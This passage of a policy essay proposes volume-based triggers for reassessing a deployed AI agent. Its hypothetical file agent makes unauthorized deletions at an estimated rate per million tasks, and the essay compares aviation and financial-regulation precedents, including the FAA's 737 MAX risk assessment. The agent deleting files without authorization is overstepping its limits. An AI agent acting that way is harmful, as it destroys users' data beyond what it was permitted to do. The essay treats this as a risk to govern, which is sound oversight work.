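Once a service has more than a million clients, the fixed number is the lower threshold, so the share of clients that an incident can affect without meeting the criterion falls as the service grows, to 1% at 10 million clients and 0.2% at 50 million. The law therefore already uses the same arithmetic as B / N, but to determine which incidents a bank must report, not to cap how many it may have. To count as major, an incident must also affect critical services and usually meet a second threshold.

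Grouping incidents by cause gives a lot of power to whoever decides the cause. The file company could blame one deletion on a confusing instruction and the next on a misread folder name, so that no two incidents are ever grouped together. It would be safer to count every unauthorized deletion toward the same total, whatever caused it.

### Four triggers

The simplest usage trigger is a set multiple of the volume last assessed. If the file company assessed its agent at 100 million tasks a year and chose a multiple of two, it would reassess at 200 million and again at 400 million. This requires only a count of tasks, so it works even if nobody knows the misbehavior rate. But it ignores how much of the budget was left. A model assessed at 90% of its budget would exceed it long before its volume doubled, while one assessed at 1% would be reassessed six times before exceeding it.

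A company could avoid this trigger by selling the same model as three products with 90 million tasks each. None would reach 200 million, although together they would handle 270 million. Article 13 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a law on the largest online platforms, prohibits companies from acting to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to get around the law's numerical thresholds (reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*). A company could also rerun an old test at 190 million tasks, call it an assessment and start again from a higher baseline. To prevent that, only a full assessment should reset the baseline.

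The second trigger is a forecast that the crossing volume is near. It is tied directly to the budget, so it doesn't require a reassessment while plenty of the budget remains. But it needs a good estimate of the misbehavior rate, and it can't cover kinds of misbehavior that nobody has found yet. It is also easy to manipulate, because a company that wants to avoid a reassessment can choose a slightly lower rate or slightly slower growth, and can defend either choice. The company should therefore settle its forecasting method before it knows the result.

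A third trigger fires when the company is using its budget too fast. Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, a guide for engineers running online services, explains that an alert that waits until the error budget is gone comes too late to help. It suggests starting with two alerts, one for using 2% of the budget in an hour and another for 5% in six hours. For a 30-day budget, those rates are 14.4 times and 6 times the pace that would use it up in exactly 30 days. Applied to the file agent's budget of 1,000 deletions a year, the same multiples mean about 20 deletions in 12 hours or 50 in three days. A faulty update that caused 1,100 deletions in a day would set off the first alert within half an hour.

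An agent that deletes files at three times the budgeted pace would use up the year's budget in four months without triggering either alert. The company therefore also needs a slower alert, perhaps at 125 deletions in a month, which is one and a half times the even pace of 83. The company should not make an alert wait until a high rate has lasted for a fixed time. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* shows that with a one-hour wait, a complete outage would use 140% of a 30-day budget before the alert. Each brief recovery would also restart the wait.

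Counting incidents can reveal faults that forecasts missed, but only after they have done harm and only if somebody records them. Counting is useless for the rarest incidents, such as an agent disabling a hospital's records system. Companies can delay a trigger based on these counts by confirming customers' reports slowly, unless reports count until someone rules them out.

The fourth trigger is a new kind of user or tool. It can fire before any harm occurs, for instance when the file company plans to let its agent empty the recycle bin. By itself, it misses growth in volume alone, as most current frameworks do. It also misses gradual changes in what existing customers ask for and tools that customers connect themselves. A company could describe a new tool as an improvement to an old one, so the rule should list powers, such as deleting, overwriting or moving files, instead of product names.

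| Trigger | What it needs | What it misses | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the volume last assessed | A count of tasks | How much of the budget was left, and any change in the misbehavior rate | Split the product, merge tasks, or reset the baseline with a thin assessment |
| Crossing volume is near | Budget, misbehavior rate and growth forecast | Unknown kinds of misbehavior and sudden growth | Choose a low rate or slow growth |
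| Budget use is too fast | A reliable count of incidents | Very rare incidents and unrecorded ones | Record or confirm incidents slowly |
| New kind of user or tool | A list of user groups and powers | Plain growth and gradual change | Define "new" narrowly |

A company can use all four triggers and act on whichever fires first. The volume multiple is worth keeping even when the forecast is good, because it doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of the misbehavior rate.

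### How early the trigger has to fire

Suppose the file agent starts at 100 million tasks a year and its volume doubles every six months. At 4 deletions per million tasks, its crossing volume is 250 million tasks a year, which it reaches after about eight months. If a reassessment takes three months, it has to start about five months after launch, when volume is near 177 million. In general:

trigger volume = crossing volume / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

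If the lead time is three months and volume doubles every six months, the trigger volume is the crossing volume divided by the square root of 2. A trigger set at twice the assessed volume would fire at 200 million, six months after launch, leaving less than two months for work that takes three.

A reassessment doesn't prevent deletions until somebody acts on it. If engineers need another six weeks to prepare a fix, the lead time becomes four and a half months and the trigger volume drops to about 149 million, so a multiple of 1.5 would be about right for this agent.

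Once the agent reaches the crossing volume, it causes deletions at a rate of more than 1,000 a year. It would have caused only about 430 in total by then, and would use up the budget of 1,000 about 13 months after launch. If the company relied only on the alert at 125 deletions a month, it would learn of the problem about a year after launch. That would leave only a month before the thousandth deletion, which is too short for the reassessment, let alone the fix.

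The calculation changes a great deal if the misbehavior rate is uncertain. Suppose the company's estimate of 4 per million could be too high or too low by a factor of three, which is well within the range of errors OpenAI found when it forecast rates before release.

| True rate, per million tasks | Crossing volume, tasks per year | When volume reaches it | Trigger volume for a three-month reassessment | When the trigger fires |
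|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 750 million | 17 months after launch | 530 million | 14 months after launch |
| 4 | 250 million | 8 months | 177 million | 5 months |
| 12 | 83 million | Before launch | 59 million | Before launch |

At the highest rate, the agent is over its budget from the first day, at a pace of 1,200 deletions a year. No volume trigger can help with that, so the company's first task is to get a better estimate of the rate. A month of use at the launch pace is about 8.3 million tasks, which would produce about 11 deletions at the lowest rate, 33 at the middle rate and 100 at the highest, so one month of careful counting would be enough to tell the rates apart.

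If the company counted 33 deletions, the rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 5.6 per million. If it planned for the upper end, its crossing volume would be 180 million, and it would have to start its three-month reassessment at about 127 million, only two months after launch.

If use grows fast enough, no trigger leaves enough time to reassess. With use growing tenfold every three months and a rate of 4 per million, a three-month reassessment would have to start at 25 million tasks a year, which is a quarter of the volume at launch. The company would have to do the reassessment before launch, shorten it, or cap volume until it is finished.

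### Five responses

The best response is usually to lower the misbehavior rate. Cutting it from 4 to 2 per million raises the crossing volume from 250 million to 500 million, which gives the company six more months, the time use takes to double. If use doubled every month, the same improvement would give it only one more month.

Slowing growth works sooner and doesn't depend on an engineering success. The company could use a waiting list, charge more or limit how many tasks each customer can run. Even a partial slowdown leaves more time for other work. If the trigger fires at 177 million tasks a year and the company stretches the doubling time from six months to a year, it has six months to finish the reassessment instead of three. However, some customers may go to a worse agent.

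Restricting the riskiest uses can reduce deletions without affecting most customers. Suppose a feature for cleaning up whole drives accounts for 5% of 250 million tasks and half of the 1,000 deletions. It deletes files 40 times per million tasks, while other tasks average about 2.1 per million. Switching it off would prevent as many deletions as halving the overall rate. But customers may then ask the agent to clean up their folders one at a time, so the company has to check whether deletions rise elsewhere. Asking customers to approve a list of files before a cleanup might prevent most of the harm and keep the feature available.

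Withdrawal can mean going back to the previous version or taking the agent off the market. Going back is quick and easy if the company has kept the old version ready, and after a faulty update it shouldn't have to wait for a reassessment. Taking the agent off the market makes more sense for the most severe kinds of misbehavior, but it also hurts people who depend on the agent, and they need to keep access to their files.

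The company can also raise the budget, but the budget won't limit anything if the company raises it every time it runs short. An increase is defensible if the reason for the old number has changed, for example because the company has hired a second support team. The company should announce the new total before it uses up the old one, explain its reasons and say who will bear the extra losses.

### How long a known fault may stay in service

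While a company prepares its response, it has to decide whether people can keep using the model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, faces this decision whenever someone finds a fault in aircraft that are already flying. Its method, described in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), starts with this calculation:

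fleet risk = expected number of faults × chance that a fault leads to an accident × severity

The expected number of faults depends on how many aircraft will fly, how much and for how long, including aircraft not yet built. The FAA compares the results with guidelines for the whole fleet and for each person on board.

| What the FAA estimates | Guideline | Meaning of a higher figure |
|---|---|---|
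| Fatal accidents over the fleet's remaining life, with no fix | 0.02 for passenger airliners | The fault may need correcting |
| Each person's risk of fatal injury, with no fix | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | The fault may need correcting even if the fleet is small |
| Deaths across the fleet while the fix is under way | 3 | The fix is taking too long |
| Each person's risk while the fix is under way | 1 in a million per flight hour | Urgent action may be necessary |
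| Each person's risk while the fix is under way | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | The aircraft should not carry commercial passengers |

The fleet guidelines are fixed totals, so the risk they allow per flight falls as the fleet grows. The per-flight-hour guidelines work like a per-person cap and protect people who fly on a rare but dangerous type of aircraft.

To decide how urgent a fix is, the FAA estimates the deaths expected in the next 90 days. It also calculates the "Outer Marker Time", the time until expected deaths would reach the guideline of 3 if nobody acted. For the file agent, the equivalent is the date its budget would run out.

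The FAA used this method on the Boeing 737 MAX after a Lion Air crash in October 2018. On November 7 it issued an emergency directive about how pilots should respond to the fault. On December 3 it completed an estimate that, without a fix, the fault would cause 15.4 crashes and kill 2,921 people over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The crash estimate is about 770 times the guideline of 0.02.

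The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Between the October crash and the following March, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. At that pace, a fleet doubles in about seven months, not much slower than the file agent's volume does. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people, as FlightGlobal reported.

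A rough calculation helps explain how a fault with such a high lifetime crash estimate could seem tolerable for a few months. The estimate covered 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years. If each aircraft flew for all 30 years, 15.4 crashes would be about one for every 9,400 years of service by a single aircraft. At that rate, with about 350 aircraft in service, there would be roughly a 2% chance of a crash in the seven months from December to July, and about four expected deaths, close to the guideline of 3. The FAA's own figures for those months may have been different.

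The estimate also depended heavily on the FAA's assumption that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when the aircraft's flight-control software, called MCAS, wrongly pushed the nose down. If half of all pilots had failed, the expected number of crashes would have been 50 times higher, or about one in those seven months. Some evidence suggested that the assumption was too optimistic. FAA guidance expects pilots to recognize and react to this kind of failure within four seconds, but in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

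Boeing told FlightGlobal that the timeline for the fix was fully consistent with the FAA's analysis and established process. If so, following the process wasn't enough. The National Academies found that FAA guidance compared only single best estimates with the guidelines and had no rule for handling uncertainty. It also had no documented independent review and no instructions for adding up the risks of several faults in the same type of aircraft. A later review, reported by HSToday, found that the FAA lacked data on how pilots react to unusual situations and hadn't updated its guidance in over a decade.

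The file company could make the same mistake at launch. Its estimate of 4 deletions per million is below its limit of 10, but the range of 1.3 to 12 extends above it. The National Academies recommend special care in such cases. The FAA could collect more data before it decides, or rely more on other protections, such as backup systems. A reliable way to restore deleted files would be a good backup for the file agent.

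The FAA has no numerical threshold for grounding an aircraft. Only the Administrator can ground one, and the National Academies think it should stay that way. The FAA's draft policy, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, treats the risk estimate as one of several factors. Discretion is useful when an official wants to act sooner than the risk estimate requires, but it is riskier when it lets a faulty aircraft stay in service, especially if the person responsible hasn't seen the estimate. The House Transportation Committee could not find out which of the FAA's senior leaders knew about the December 2018 estimate.

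Growth also makes a fault take longer to fix. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes a later problem with the same aircraft that could let smoke into the cockpit. The watchdog urged the FAA to track how long the permanent fix would take on all the aircraft, because Boeing kept building more of them. A software company can update its customers' software much faster, but it has a similar backlog if many of them stay on old versions.

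### A model clause

A clause for the invented file company might read as follows. The numbers suit an agent whose use doubles every six months.

1. The company accepts at most 1,000 expected unauthorized deletions in any 12 months, from all its products, versions and affiliates combined. It may not split a product or redefine a task to stay below a number in this clause.
2. The operations team counts tasks every week and deletions every day. It adds an estimate of the deletions that monitoring misses, and it counts customers' reports until someone rules them out. An outside auditor checks the counts every three months.
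3. The company starts a full reassessment within a week if:
   - the yearly pace of tasks reaches 1.5 times the pace at the last full reassessment;
   - the forecast puts the crossing volume less than five months away, using the upper end of the range for the misbehavior rate;
   - the agent causes 125 deletions in a month; or
   - a group of users missing from the last tests reaches 5% of tasks.
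4. The company completes a reassessment before it gives the agent any new power to delete, overwrite or move files. If the agent causes 20 deletions in 12 hours or 50 in three days, the operations team withdraws the latest update the same day.
5. The head of safety, who does not report to the sales department, receives every estimate and chooses the response within three months. Until then, the company keeps volume below the crossing volume. If the head of safety misses the deadline, the company stops accepting new customers.
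6. Only the board may raise the budget. It must do so before the old budget runs out, and it must publish its reasons.
7. Every three months, the company publishes the number of tasks, the recorded and estimated deletions, the range for the misbehavior rate, the budget remaining, and each trigger that fired with the response to it.

The five months in the third paragraph allow three for the reassessment, six weeks for a fix and a small margin.

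The company does the counting because only it can see its traffic. The Digital Markets Act also relies on companies to report when they reach its thresholds. In November 2025, according to the European Commission, Apple reported that its advertising and maps services had reached them, and argued in the same submission that neither should fall under the strictest rules. The Commission then had 45 working days to assess the argument. The file agent's volume would grow by about 27% in that time, so the clause limits volume while a decision is pending.

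The company also has a reason to keep quiet. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting on the grounds that developers can usually see a danger before anyone else but have the least incentive to report it. A company may object that publishing its number of tasks would help its rivals. It could instead publish a rounded figure and give the auditor the exact one. If it published only the share of the budget used, outsiders couldn't check the limit.

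The volume multiple would be a nuisance for very small developers, since a product can go from 1,000 tasks a year to 1,500 in an afternoon. The EU's financial rules exempt the smallest companies from grouping recurring incidents. For the file agent, the multiple could start to apply once expected deletions reach 10% of the budget. At the highest plausible rate of 12 deletions per million tasks, this would happen at about 8 million tasks a year.
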